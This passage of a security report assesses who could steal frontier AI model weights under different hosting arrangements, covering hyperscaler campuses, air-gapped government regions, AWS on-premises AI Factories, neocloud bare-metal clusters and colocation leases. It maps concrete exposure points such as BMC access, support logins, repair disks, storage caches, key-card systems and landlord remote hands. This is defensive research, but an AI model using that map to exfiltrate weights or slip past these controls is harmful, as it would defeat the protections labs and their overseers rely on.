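A dedicated campus also makes the target easier to find. In a public region, a thief who gets into the building still has to work out which of many thousands of racks hold the weights, whereas at New Carlisle most of the racks might hold them. Epoch AI dates the opening of each building from finished roofs and generators in satellite images, and a foreign intelligence service can presumably do better.

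Amazon keeps control of nearly everything else. It says that building its own hardware lets it "control every aspect of the technology stack", from the parts of a chip to the design of the data center, and presents this as a way to cut costs and fix faults quickly. For security, the arrangement gives Anthropic fewer outside suppliers to worry about, but it removes a check that Anthropic would have on a rented Nvidia GPU, whose attestation reports depend on Nvidia and not on the operator. At Rainier, Amazon both designed the accelerator and operates it, so a report signed by the chip would give Anthropic no assurance independent of Amazon.

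Forlini reports that Anthropic, in its stock market filing, listed as a business risk that its cloud suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also competitors, might put their own computing needs first and might "gain insight" into how it operates. They could gain such insight without the model weights, because an operator can see how many servers are busy and how much power they draw, and perhaps guess from this when a large training run has started.

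Anthropic built software that distributes its work across the chips of several clouds so that it depends less on any one supplier. This protects it if a supplier raises prices or runs short of capacity. It does not help keep the model weights secret and may make them easier to steal, because each additional operator that serves Claude has a full copy and a thief can target the least secure one.

### Isolated government regions

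A cloud region is a cluster of data centers in one area with its own set of the provider's services. Some regions are air-gapped, with no network connection to the outside. AWS runs several for US classified work. It promises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, with round-the-clock support from US citizens with security clearances.

An Amazon job advertisement, reposted by the job board AbilityLinks, sought a manager for air-gapped regions, which have no physical or logical connection to AWS's commercial networks. The manager's team covers data center operations, network design, the software tools that run the infrastructure, and physical security. Amazon's own staff therefore administer and guard these regions, while the government sets the rules for the site, accredits it and decides who gets a clearance.

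The business has grown quickly. AWS opened a second Secret region, in the western United States, built and operated to intelligence community directives (AWS, 2025). In June 2026 it opened its Secret Cloud to private companies with classified work (Konkel, 2026). On the same day the NNSA, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud environment with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons secrets (NNSA, 2026). AWS offers generative AI in the Secret Cloud, but only to cleared organizations, so a lab would need clearances before it could rent machines there for itself.

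The air gap blocks the attack that worked against Microsoft in 2023, because an attacker with a forged token has no network route to the system that would accept it. It also makes copying the weights out much harder, because an administrator cannot upload them to an outside server and would have to carry them through a guarded door.

Agencies share these regions with one another and, since June 2026, with contractors, although all of them have been vetted. The provider's engineers most likely write and test the software outside the region, and someone has to bring updates in. The air gap would not keep out a back door hidden in an update, but it would make the back door harder for an attacker to use.

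### The engineers behind the Pentagon's cloud

A government that pays for a separate cloud usually expects different people to run it. In 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica found that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems of the US Defense Department. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the department's categories for sensitive information just below classified, including material that directly supports military operations. These systems were less strictly separated than the air-gapped classified regions described above, but the department still required anyone handling their data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident.

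Microsoft's engineers were all over the world, so it hired US citizens with clearances as "digital escorts". The process went like this:

1. An engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a maintenance job.
2. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on a video call.
3. The engineer described the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort typed or pasted the commands into the federal cloud.

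Officially, only the escort touched the system, but most escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global, a contractor, advertised one of these jobs from $18 an hour. The job mainly required a clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and said the arrangement provided "a recording and a witness".

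NIST's guidance already covered maintenance by people without clearances. It called for escorts who were both cleared and technically qualified, and Microsoft consistently met only the first condition. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, said Defense Department officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley rejected this because the labor would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, whereas escorts were "the path of least resistance".

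Microsoft replied that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". It said that escorts were trained in protecting data and in the specific commands they used, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked whether requests were safe. It also pointed to automated code reviews and monitoring. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, added that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and said he considered the remaining risk minimal. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, also defended the arrangement, saying the experts only gave guidance to authorized administrators.

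The safeguards may well have caught crude attacks. ProPublica found no evidence that an escorted engineer had ever attacked the government, though it said this would be difficult to know. But having "no direct access" doesn't stop an engineer from causing harm, because a command does the same thing whoever types it. If the escort typing a command can't understand it, the engineer who wrote it is effectively deciding what happens. Logs help after the fact, but one escort told ProPublica that while a malicious update would "absolutely" get caught, they had no idea whether that would happen before it did damage.

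Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the Defense Department and reported that it did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, had not known about the practice, and DISA's spokesperson at first could not find anyone who had heard of it. A customer that relies on its provider's documents to identify its administrators can go years without learning who they are.

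Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded quickly, writing that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. It also reported that Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work, and that Hegseth sent the company a warning and ordered an audit. In September 2025, according to ProPublica, the department banned cloud vendors from using personnel based in China on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. The record requirement implies that some foreign engineers will continue to do maintenance, so the rule is narrower than Hegseth's statement. ProPublica reported that Microsoft would not say whether it would replace the engineers in China with others abroad or keep using escorts, but confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community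 Cloud, which serves civilian agencies.

None of this involved AI models, but the incentives would be the same for a lab's weights. Few people understand how a large cloud service works internally, and the operator needs them when it breaks. Cleared staff who can enter commands are much easier to hire than cleared staff who know the system as well as its developers. AWS promises support from cleared US citizens, but Microsoft could have said the same of its escorts, so a customer also needs to ask who writes the commands that cleared staff enter. The air gap makes remote guidance more awkward, and DISA described escorting only in unclassified environments. It is unclear whether other providers have used escorts. AWS and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not respond.

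### Provider equipment in the customer's building

With AWS AI Factories, the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and runs its own servers, accelerators, storage and network on the customer's site. AWS introduced the product in December 2025 for governments and regulated industries. In August 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia for federal AI factories with 100,000 GPUs (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*).

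Anthropic's models became available in customers' on-premises environments on December 2, 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among those looking to use them. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with the stronger Claude Fable available in a limited number of regions.

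Amazon markets this as a way for customers to keep their data on their own premises, and for a bank's records it may be a real improvement. But it gives Anthropic less control over its model weights, which are its most valuable asset. The machines need the weights to answer prompts inside the bank, so the weights sit in a customer's building, on machines run by a supplier, and Anthropic controls neither the building nor the machines. Amazon says that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic, so the lab has influence through its contract but relies on others to comply with it.

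The customer has physical control of the site, so it can keep AWS's technicians out, cut the electricity or unplug the network. It could also break its agreement and open a server or carry one away. If the disks were encrypted, a server that is switched off would yield little data. A running server is more vulnerable, because commercial protections generally don't cover physical attacks and a customer who controls the room has the time and privacy to carry one out.

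AWS tells prospective buyers that only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure. Without AWS, the customer would still have the servers but could not update them, repair them or log in to their underlying software. The customer can decide which accounts may use the factory, but AWS's software enforces that decision.

Commands that control the machines in an AWS factory can come from outside it, and AWS could presumably change the firmware without entering the building. Each factory connects over AWS's own network to a parent region, an ordinary AWS region elsewhere, and customers manage it through that region's console. Training and inference stay inside the factory unless the customer chooses to use services in the region. AWS would still need the customer's cooperation to replace a failed disk, or to recover its hardware if the relationship broke down. Google sells an air-gapped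 version of its Distributed Cloud that needs no connection to Google. This prevents remote control, but someone on site then has to hold the administrator accounts.

Splitting physical security and system administration between two companies gives an AI Factory one protection that Rainier lacks. At Rainier, the guards and administrators all answer to Amazon, while an insider at an AI Factory who needed both physical and administrative access would have to recruit someone at another company. The split doesn't help against a thief who needs only one kind of access, and it requires the lab to trust two companies.

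AWS again points to Nitro to address worries about its own access. Amazon says that the latest version, v7, gives "Zero Operator Access" for both Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. AWS's promise for AI Factories, like its service terms, does not mention object storage, although the factories include it. Customers can keep their encryption keys outside AWS, but this protects their data, not Anthropic's weights. The keys to those weights presumably have to be available to AWS, because it runs the service that loads them.

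AWS will also work with customers on nationality or clearance rules for "local personnel". The word "local" matters in light of the escort case, because a rule about the technicians who come to the building doesn't cover the engineers who maintain the parent region or the developers whose software the technicians install. To exclude foreign administrators, a customer would need the rule to cover everyone whose commands reach the machines.

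The customer may not fully control even physical access to the site. AWS will install a factory in space that the customer leases from a colocation provider, a company that rents out room in its data centers. The provider's guards and electricians then have access to the site too, and Anthropic may have no contract with the company that employs them. Several organizations can also share a factory as a "trusted community", with separate accounts and AWS's software keeping them apart, although dedicated machines were meant to avoid such sharing.

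## Reserved clusters at neoclouds

Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI accelerators and are much smaller than the hyperscalers. A lab can reserve thousands of connected accelerators from one for several years. According to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, these contracts run from tens to hundreds of megawatts, and the largest cover about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI has committed about $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, the largest neocloud.

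The lab usually gets the servers to itself and chooses how much of the software on them the provider runs. *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes three versions of CoreWeave's service. The fullest includes Kubernetes, which places programs on servers and restarts them when they fail, and Slurm, which queues training jobs. A customer can also take Kubernetes alone, or bare metal with no scheduler.

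### Bare metal and the network card

CoreWeave's customers rent whole servers, so it doesn't need a hypervisor to divide one server among several of them. Nebius and Crusoe don't split their GPU servers either, but when Nanos and colleagues wrote their review, both still ran customers in virtual machines, which make it easier to attach storage and keep networks apart. At that time, a lab at Nebius or Crusoe, unlike one at CoreWeave, would have had the provider's hypervisor beneath its software.

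In place of a hypervisor, CoreWeave uses a data processing unit (DPU) to separate customers from one another. The DPU is an Nvidia network card with its own processors and software, and it does much the same job as Amazon's Nitro cards. The customer controls the operating system and could change any of its settings, so the operating system can't provide this separation.

CoreWeave's *Nimbus* describes the software that the company runs on the DPU. When a customer asks for a private network, Nimbus writes the network's rules onto the DPU, which then routes and filters the server's traffic. The switches in the racks only forward packets. An intruder who takes over the lab's operating system can't rewrite the rules from there. Nimbus also checks that each server has joined the right customer's cluster.

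The provider therefore runs a small computer inside every server, and the lab can't inspect it. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave's storage gateway also runs on the DPU, so weights pass through it when a server loads them from storage. As on AWS, the lab can keep the weights unreadable there by encrypting the files itself.

During training, GPUs in different servers exchange data over a second, faster network, often Nvidia's InfiniBand. DPUs have generally not controlled this network. Instead, the provider assigns each customer's ports a partition key, and the hardware blocks traffic between ports that don't share a key. In 2026 Nvidia announced BlueField Astra, which puts both networks under the DPU and prevents the customer from accessing their settings. Astra comes with Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers. CoreWeave received the first rack of these in June 2026, so most clusters in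 use probably still lack Astra.

### Reinstalling, updating and repairing a server

CoreWeave blocks connections between a server's operating system and its BMC, and keeps the BMCs from communicating with one another, so that an intruder who takes over one can't use it to reach the others. Very large customers can reach the BMCs of their own servers through a gateway. Some other neoclouds give customers direct access to the BMC. Direct access lets a lab restart and reinstall its own machines, but it doesn't remove the provider's access, and it lets a hostile customer tamper with firmware that the next customer will inherit.

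The provider also decides what a server runs when it starts. According to CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle*, each new server contacts the company's management cluster, which supplies a system image, network settings and a token for joining a Kubernetes cluster. The server first joins CoreWeave's onboarding cluster, and customers receive it only after it passes testing. Someone who took over the management cluster might therefore be able to put altered software on a server before the lab received it.

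CoreWeave updates firmware before a server reaches the customer. *Day 1* describes a stage called Zap, which takes one to two hours and covers the GPUs, the BMC, the BIOS (the motherboard's boot firmware) and other parts. For bare-metal servers that don't run CoreWeave's Kubernetes or Slurm, the company lists firmware updates only at first delivery. A lab that rents these servers therefore has to agree with CoreWeave on who installs later fixes.

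According to CoreWeave's *State transitions*, the company's software either restarts a faulty server inside the cluster or removes it. The software normally waits for the customer's critical jobs to finish if the fault might be minor, but starts evicting the customer's programs at once if the fault is confirmed and serious.

CoreWeave then diagnoses the server and either repairs it or returns it to the manufacturer. Customers have no contact with it during this process. The technicians are all CoreWeave employees, according to Nanos and colleagues. A replacement comes from a pool of tested servers, and even without advance preparation the customer is missing a server for only 20 to 40 minutes. Nobody at the lab could inspect a replacement by hand in that time, so any check has to be automatic.

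CoreWeave describes its servers as having no local data storage, but it also offers a cache that keeps copies of customers' files on GPU servers' local disks. If a lab loads weights through this cache, a server sent for repair may hold part of a model. CoreWeave's descriptions of the repair process do not mention erasing these disks, so a lab has reason to require erasure in its contract.

### Logs and logins

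CoreWeave monitors logs and collects hardware readings, some through channels outside the operating system. It also tests idle servers every hour, using all of a server's GPUs for 20 to 30 minutes and stopping when the customer's work needs them. These tests catch failing hardware early, but they also mean that CoreWeave routinely runs its own code on the lab's servers.

CoreWeave employees can also log in. According to CoreWeave's *Support access management*, an employee who needs to work on a physical server typically asks for an account with administrator rights. With such an account, the employee can read almost anything in the server's main memory, including weights. Access normally expires after eight hours, and the company records every command.

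Customers can require their approval for each login, but they have to ask CoreWeave to turn this feature on. Requests lapse after two hours without an answer, and the time CoreWeave spends waiting doesn't count as downtime under its service guarantees.

The customer can receive requests and approvals in its own logging system in real time, but it gets the record of what the employee typed only on request, within 24 hours. A lab would therefore know immediately that someone had logged in, but might not know until the next day that the person had copied a file.

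AWS, by contrast, says that nobody can log in to its Nitro servers. Crusoe's practice falls between the two. Crusoe's *Support Access* says that its support engineers can't enter a customer's Kubernetes cluster until the customer turns on access. This setting only governs access to the cluster, and Crusoe still controls the layer below wherever it runs a hypervisor.

Frontier labs negotiate stricter terms. They rent bare metal and generally allow the operator only read-only access to their systems, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026). This prevents the administrator logins described above, but the provider still controls the BMCs, the DPUs and the technicians, and often the service that supplies the boot image.

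### Cleaning a server for the next customer

A lab that rents bare-metal servers doesn't have to rely on a hypervisor it can't inspect. But a customer that returns a bare-metal server may leave model weights on its disks or, as Guo and Tomlinson warn, altered firmware. Servers change hands less often when a lab reserves a cluster for years, but it still happens, because replacement servers come from a shared pool and may have been used by another customer.

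Nvidia publishes open-source software called NICo that providers can use to manage bare-metal servers. One of its design principles is that "the machine is untrustworthy", and Nvidia says that it prevents customers from reaching the BMC, which closes one route for tampering with firmware. Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* sets out what happens when a customer returns a server:

1. NICo restarts the server from its own system image and moves it off the customer's network.
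2. If the provider has enabled attestation, NICo compares measurements of the boot software with a trusted record.
3. It tells each flash drive to erase itself securely.
4. It checks a setting that makes the server overwrite its main memory on restart.
5. It clears the InfiniBand settings and the security chip that stores keys, and restarts the server to apply any pending changes.
6. It checks the parts inventory and releases the server for reuse.

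If erasing the flash drives fails, the server stays out of use. The checks on firmware are looser. Attestation is optional, and a provider can run it in a permissive mode that may not block a server with unexpected measurements. NICo compares firmware versions with the site's standard, but altered firmware could report the standard version number. Rewriting all the firmware from a clean copy would be a stronger measure, and Nvidia lists it as a manual step for sites whose policy requires it.

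CoreWeave restarts a server from a clean network image before another customer can use it, according to Nanos and colleagues. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional* (2026) describes a neocloud, tested by SemiAnalysis, where servers could move between customers without a fresh installation and all the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. vCluster blames the provider for ignoring its instructions, but it has an interest in that explanation because it makes the software the provider used to separate its customers.

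### The landlord beneath the neocloud

Most neoclouds rent the buildings that house their servers. Measured AI found that the six main neoclouds rent essentially all of their operating data halls, and that the gigawatt-scale campuses they own will first get power in 2027 or later.

| Provider | Who owns the buildings |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Landlords own nearly all of its 49 data centers. It has bought one facility in New Jersey, and its first self-built site was due in late 2026. |
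| Nebius | DataOne owns the New Jersey site that serves Microsoft. Nebius owns campuses under construction in Missouri and Pennsylvania. |
| Crusoe | It builds campuses but sold 92.3% of the venture that owns its flagship site in Abilene, Texas, to the investment firm Blue Owl. |
| Fluidstack | Landlords own all five of its US sites, and Google guarantees the rent. |

Many of these landlords are former bitcoin miners that already had land and grid connections. CoreWeave rents about 590 megawatts from one of them, Core Scientific, and has twice tried to buy the company. Core Scientific's shareholders voted down the second offer in October 2025, so CoreWeave remains a tenant.

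As with an AI Factory in leased space, the landlord may have access to the site but no contract with the lab. CoreWeave says it requires its landlords to follow two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It also keeps its hardware in locked cabinets, with cameras at each cage and aisle, according to CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance*. These measures help if a landlord's electrician enters the wrong aisle, but the lab has to trust CoreWeave to enforce them.

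The layer a neocloud controls can differ from site to site. At Abilene, Crusoe built the campus, but Oracle supplies and installs the chips and runs the cloud service that OpenAI uses. A lab assessing the technicians and administrators there would need to look at Oracle's staff rather than Crusoe's.

### What lenders can take

Neoclouds buy many of their chips with borrowed money. CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans, which let it borrow in stages. In March 2026, it took out an $8.5 billion loan of this kind to buy GPUs, backed by a contract with Meta. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes this kind of financing as tying its spending to "long-term contracted demand". Nebius took out its first GPU-backed loan, for $775 million, in July 2026.

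In a typical loan of this kind, the provider creates a special-purpose company that owns the chips and repays the debt from the customer's payments. CoreWeave describes its $8.5 billion loan as non-recourse, which generally means that if the borrower defaults, the lenders can claim the pledged assets but not the provider's other property.

While the borrower keeps up its payments, the lenders can't log in to the servers or enter the building. After a default, they can usually either take control of the special-purpose company or seize the chips and sell them. They will probably prefer to take control if the customer is still paying, because the servers keep bringing in rent. But the new owner might replace the operator, and people the lab had never assessed would then control the BMC passwords and the boot service. If the lenders sold the chips instead, the servers could leave the building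 with the lab's data still on their disks.

A lab can try to negotiate the right to approve a new operator and to erase the servers before any handover. If the neocloud becomes insolvent, the handover may happen before the lab can exercise these rights, so it also helps to encrypt the disks with keys that the lab holds.

Some servers will change customers before the lenders have been repaid. CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 that runs for about five years, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), a statement by Kirkland & Ellis, CoreWeave's law firm on the deal. The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier loans lasted until the debt matured, but those behind this one are shorter on average. CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers for the same servers, and each new customer depends on how well CoreWeave has cleaned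 the servers after the previous one.

### Neoclouds and hyperscalers compared

SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 neoclouds between April and July 2026. The testers used AI models and public descriptions of known flaws, some more than three years old. Nanos and colleagues report finding open BMC networks, missing or misconfigured InfiniBand keys, and storage servers that didn't properly enforce customers' permissions. At one provider, several flaws together let them run code on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated between two of their own accounts. Across the providers, the flaws exposed information about banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. The testers told the providers, which fixed the problems.

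Many of these flaws expose customers who share equipment, so they matter less to a lab whose cluster has its own network and storage. An open BMC network could still threaten such a lab if other customers at the site can reach it. The study has no hyperscaler results for comparison. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market, but the flaws were already public and the providers could check the findings.

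Hyperscalers have had different failures, such as the theft of a Microsoft signing key and Microsoft's use of escorted engineers in China. Microsoft's size made the theft more damaging, because one identity system served customers around the world. A neocloud's identity system protects fewer customers, though one of them may be a frontier lab.

The neoclouds' public evidence of how they limit their own staff consists largely of their own documentation and audits. CoreWeave has a SOC 2 Type II report for both its bare-metal and Kubernetes services. For such a report, an auditor assesses whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of time, but does not try to break in. AWS has published stronger evidence, in the outside review of Nitro and the proofs for one component. Hyperscalers also invite outsiders to look for flaws, and Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the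 most serious ones. Together was the only neocloud Nanos and colleagues knew of that paid for reports of flaws.

Neoclouds also differ widely. Nanos and colleagues called CoreWeave the only neocloud with "a hyperscaler mentality" toward security, and some users complained that its restrictions got in the way of their work. Their review describes attestation of server firmware at CoreWeave, but in December 2025 the company said it was still developing a system to verify GPUs, DPUs and main processors together. To check a replacement server without trusting CoreWeave's word, a lab would need to ask which of these components it can already verify.

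## Wholesale colocation

In wholesale colocation, a tenant leases whole data halls for years at a time. The landlord supplies the building, electricity, cooling and guards, and the tenant installs its own servers and runs them with its own staff and software. Neoclouds lease much of their space on roughly these terms, and Anthropic started signing its own leases in 2026.

The tenant controls the management plane and the firmware, except for the part of the firmware that the chipmaker controls. The landlord has no account on the servers.

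The landlord runs the building's computers, which start the generators, open coolant valves and control which doors each key card opens. An intruder who stopped the coolant would force the servers to shut down, which could interrupt a training run but wouldn't reveal any weights. The key-card system is more useful to a thief, because someone with administrator rights on it can give a stranger a valid card and perhaps delete the record of its use.

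### Guards, key cards and cameras

Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the data center developer's August 28, 2025 lease with CoreWeave. The lease covers six data halls in one building, each with about 40,000 square feet and 25 megawatts of power, for a total of 150 megawatts. Applied Digital redacted terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors, and it omitted the lease's schedules.

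The landlord, a subsidiary of Applied Digital, provides round-the-clock guards on site, key cards for the building and the halls, and video surveillance in the halls. CoreWeave may enter its halls at any hour, subject to the landlord's access systems, so its technicians need a card that the landlord's system accepts even to repair CoreWeave's own servers.

The public text doesn't show how easily the landlord's people can enter the halls. Section 7.1 requires the landlord to provide the access systems, but Applied Digital redacted the rest of the section after a reference to Schedule N. Section 17.16, titled "Access by Landlord", is redacted except for another reference to Schedule N, a schedule the company left out of the public text.

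The lease refers to Schedule N in at least five places. The landlord promises to comply with it, the guards, cards and cameras must meet its terms, and the landlord's right of entry is subject to it. CoreWeave evidently negotiated some limits, though these could range from a sign-in sheet to an escort for every electrician. A lab that rents from CoreWeave could ask to see the schedule, but CoreWeave may not be free to show it because the lease has a confidentiality clause, which Applied Digital blacked out in full.

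The landlord also reserves the right to monitor everyone who enters or leaves the building, by closed-circuit television or other means. Cameras in the halls would record an electrician who opened the wrong cabinet. They would also show the landlord, or anyone who broke into its video system, which racks are new and which technicians work on them. CoreWeave's own cameras give it a second record that the landlord can't edit. The lease seems to allow these cameras, since CoreWeave doesn't need consent for customary installations that don't affect the building's structure or systems.

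Landlords controlled physical access under this kind of lease before AI labs needed the space. Temple Green Data and Rhodium Renewables' *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022), for a bitcoin-mining site in Texas, has many of the same clauses under the same numbers, including "Access by Landlord" at 17.16, so the two contracts probably come from one template. Under it, too, the landlord controls entry to the site and patrols access to the buildings. Bitcoin-mining machines hold almost nothing worth copying, so a lab shouldn't assume that the standard wording protects secrets. Any protection written for model weights is more likely to be in an added schedule.

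### Repairs, cables and remote hands

Under Section 8 of the Applied Digital lease, CoreWeave maintains the inside of the halls and its own equipment. The landlord maintains the liquid cooling, the units that distribute power to the halls, the backup power, the fire suppression and the access systems.

Several of these jobs probably take the landlord's technicians close to the servers, because coolant pipes and power cables run all the way to the racks. The landlord schedules routine maintenance. CoreWeave can ask to change the schedule at least 30 days before a planned job, and pays any extra cost if the landlord can accommodate the change. This gives CoreWeave time to arrange an escort. It is harder to arrange one for a coolant leak in the middle of the night, because the repair can't wait long.

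CoreWeave is responsible for cleaning the halls, but the landlord's cleaners clean the storage space that comes with the lease, where CoreWeave may well keep spare parts. Someone who tampered with a spare there would not need to enter a hall, because a technician would later install the part in a server.

CoreWeave takes over the halls in six phases, and the lease lets it start work in a hall before the formal handover, so builders could still be finishing one hall while servers run next door.

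CoreWeave has to order every connection between its systems and the telecom carriers through the landlord, and the cables join in two "meet-me rooms". It can bring in carriers of its choice, but the landlord maintains the cable route from the halls to these rooms. Someone who tapped a cable there would learn little if the lab encrypted its traffic, though they might notice an unusually large transfer. CoreWeave has more say over electricity, because it can take over the landlord's contract with the utility.

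Many colocation landlords also sell "remote hands", meaning their technicians do physical jobs for the tenant, such as restarting a server, moving a cable or replacing a disk. This helps tenants with no staff nearby, but it weakens the separation between the two companies because the landlord's technicians have permission to open the tenant's servers. If a technician fits an extra device or keeps a disk they replaced, the door log and cameras may show nothing unusual.

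The public text of the CoreWeave lease has no remote-hands clause. The landlord has no obligation to repair the tenant's equipment, and CoreWeave's own technicians do that work. The heading of section 7 includes "Additional Services", but none of the clauses under it describes any. Remote-hands terms might be in one of the missing schedules or in a separate agreement.

### A new landlord

Section 16.4 of the Applied Digital lease limits who can replace CoreWeave's landlord. The landlord can't sell the building before it has delivered the last hall, except to an affiliate. After that, it needs CoreWeave's approval unless the buyer is an "Acceptable Counterparty". Such a buyer can't be a competitor of CoreWeave, be under sanctions or be in a major legal dispute with CoreWeave. It must also have experience running similar sites, including liquid cooling, or retain an operator that does.

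For this purpose, CoreWeave's competitors are the companies it names as competitors in its latest report to investors, plus a limited number of others that it can add by written notice. Applied Digital redacted the limit. If a buyer was not on the list when it signed a letter of intent, and CoreWeave adds it only after learning its name or after the deal becomes public, the sale can still go through as long as it closes within a set number of months.

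This clause protects CoreWeave's business better than it protects a lab's weights. A rival AI developer may be a customer of CoreWeave rather than a competitor, so it could perhaps buy the building where another lab's model runs. To prevent this, the lab would have to persuade CoreWeave to use one of its extra places on the list before a buyer appeared.

A lender could also end up choosing the landlord. Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, a Japanese bank, holds a construction mortgage on the property as agent for the lenders. The restrictions on sale don't prevent the landlord from pledging its interest in the lease as collateral. If the lenders foreclosed, CoreWeave would normally keep its halls and pay rent to the new owner, on terms in another missing schedule.

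The landlord has waived any claim on CoreWeave's equipment as security for the rent, so it can't withhold the servers in a dispute over payment. But if CoreWeave fails to collect its property within 30 days of a written notice after the lease ends, the landlord can dispose of that property, including disks, however it likes. CoreWeave would be unlikely to abandon servers worth billions of dollars while it was financially healthy, but it might leave old drives in a storeroom if it became insolvent.

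### What SF Compute requires

SF Compute's *Colo Requirements* (2026) lists what a data center must offer before the company, which sells GPU time, will put its machines there. SF Compute needs about 2 megawatts, enough for 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, so it has much less bargaining power than CoreWeave. The list took effect on July 7, 2026, and SF Compute's contracts cite that version.

| Security item | Status |
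|---|---|
| Measures to keep unauthorized people out of the hall and away from the hardware | Required |
| Badge readers, visitor logs and a mantrap (an entrance with two doors that don't open at once) | Required |
| Staff on duty at all hours, on site or at a remote operations center | Required |
| Access for SF Compute at all hours, and an inspection on request, in person or by video | Required |
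| SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and PCI-DSS (a standard for handling payment cards) | Required |
| A cage for SF Compute's machines alone | Preferred |
| A perimeter fence | Preferred |

Without a cage, SF Compute's servers could be in the same open room as other tenants' machines, and those tenants' technicians could walk past them. The staffing rule allows a building with nobody on site at night if someone monitors it remotely, whereas CoreWeave's landlord has to keep guards on site. SF Compute may accept a site that lacks a required item if the landlord commits to fixing the problem within a set period, such as 60 days.

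The CoreWeave lease is looser on certification in that it gives the landlord six months after the first hall's lease begins to obtain its security certificates. Applied Digital redacted which certificates these are, while SF Compute names them.

SF Compute doesn't mention background checks, cameras, remote hands or any limit on the landlord's right to enter. With only 128 servers, it would struggle to justify having its own technician on every shift. When a machine fails, it therefore has to send someone or ask the landlord's staff for help.

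Most of the list concerns power, cooling and connectivity, and two of those items affect security. SF Compute requires two 100-gigabit connections to its space, with no restrictions on data going in or out. This is sensible for a business that moves a lot of data, but it also means that nothing on the landlord's side would slow the theft of a model. Any limit on outgoing traffic has to come from SF Compute's own network equipment.

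The other item is the power strips in the racks. If the landlord supplies them, they must be "switched", meaning an administrator can turn individual outlets on and off remotely. Anyone with the login can restart a server this way, so SF Compute would need to take over that login to control the whole management plane.

### Anthropic as the tenant

To prepare for leasing its own data centers, Anthropic hired a manager from the data center company Stack Infrastructure and another who had spent six years building data centers at Google, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*.

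On June 11, 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers totaling over 1 gigawatt of capacity, and planned to manage the sites itself. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). Google, which might guarantee the rent, would not comment on what it called rumors or speculation, and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to Tucson Post's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

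Preliminary agreements can fall through, but Anthropic has since signed at least one full lease. On July 6 the data center developer TeraWulf announced that it would lease Anthropic a site it is building on the grounds of a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. Anthropic will pay $19 billion over 20 years, and the first part of the site should open in the second half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026).

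An energy plan that TeraWulf (2026) submitted to Kentucky officials gives an unusually detailed picture of who will work there. TeraWulf will spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and permanent infrastructure. Anthropic will fund the servers, at a cost of about $10 billion. TeraWulf expects to employ 95 people full time:

- 56 operators and relief operators
- 15 operations and maintenance technicians
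- seven IT technicians
- four security staff
- 13 others, among them facilities workers, supervisors, an engineer and a human resources representative

The security staff is small. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and four people on 40-hour weeks supply 160. TeraWulf's own employees could therefore barely keep one guard on duty at a time on a 790-acre campus. TeraWulf may also hire a security company, or Anthropic may bring its own guards.

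TeraWulf does not explain why it needs seven IT technicians when its tenant brings the servers. They may maintain the building's own computers or provide remote hands. Anthropic would want to know which, because remote hands work involves touching its machines.

TeraWulf thinks its tenant may need up to the same number of full-time staff as TeraWulf does. On that estimate, about 190 people would regularly work at the site, and Anthropic would employ only half of them. Contractors who repair chillers and technicians from the chip supplier would also visit. The two electricity cooperatives that serve the site have the right to enter the property to reach their equipment and meters, though that shouldn't take them into the data halls.

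Leasing directly would still mean that Anthropic doesn't have to trust a large group of people, the cloud company administrators with access to the BMCs. It could choose and vet everyone who logs in to the machines. But it would also have to test, update and repair the servers, which a neocloud does for its customers. A lab that does this badly could end up less secure than one that rents from a competent provider.

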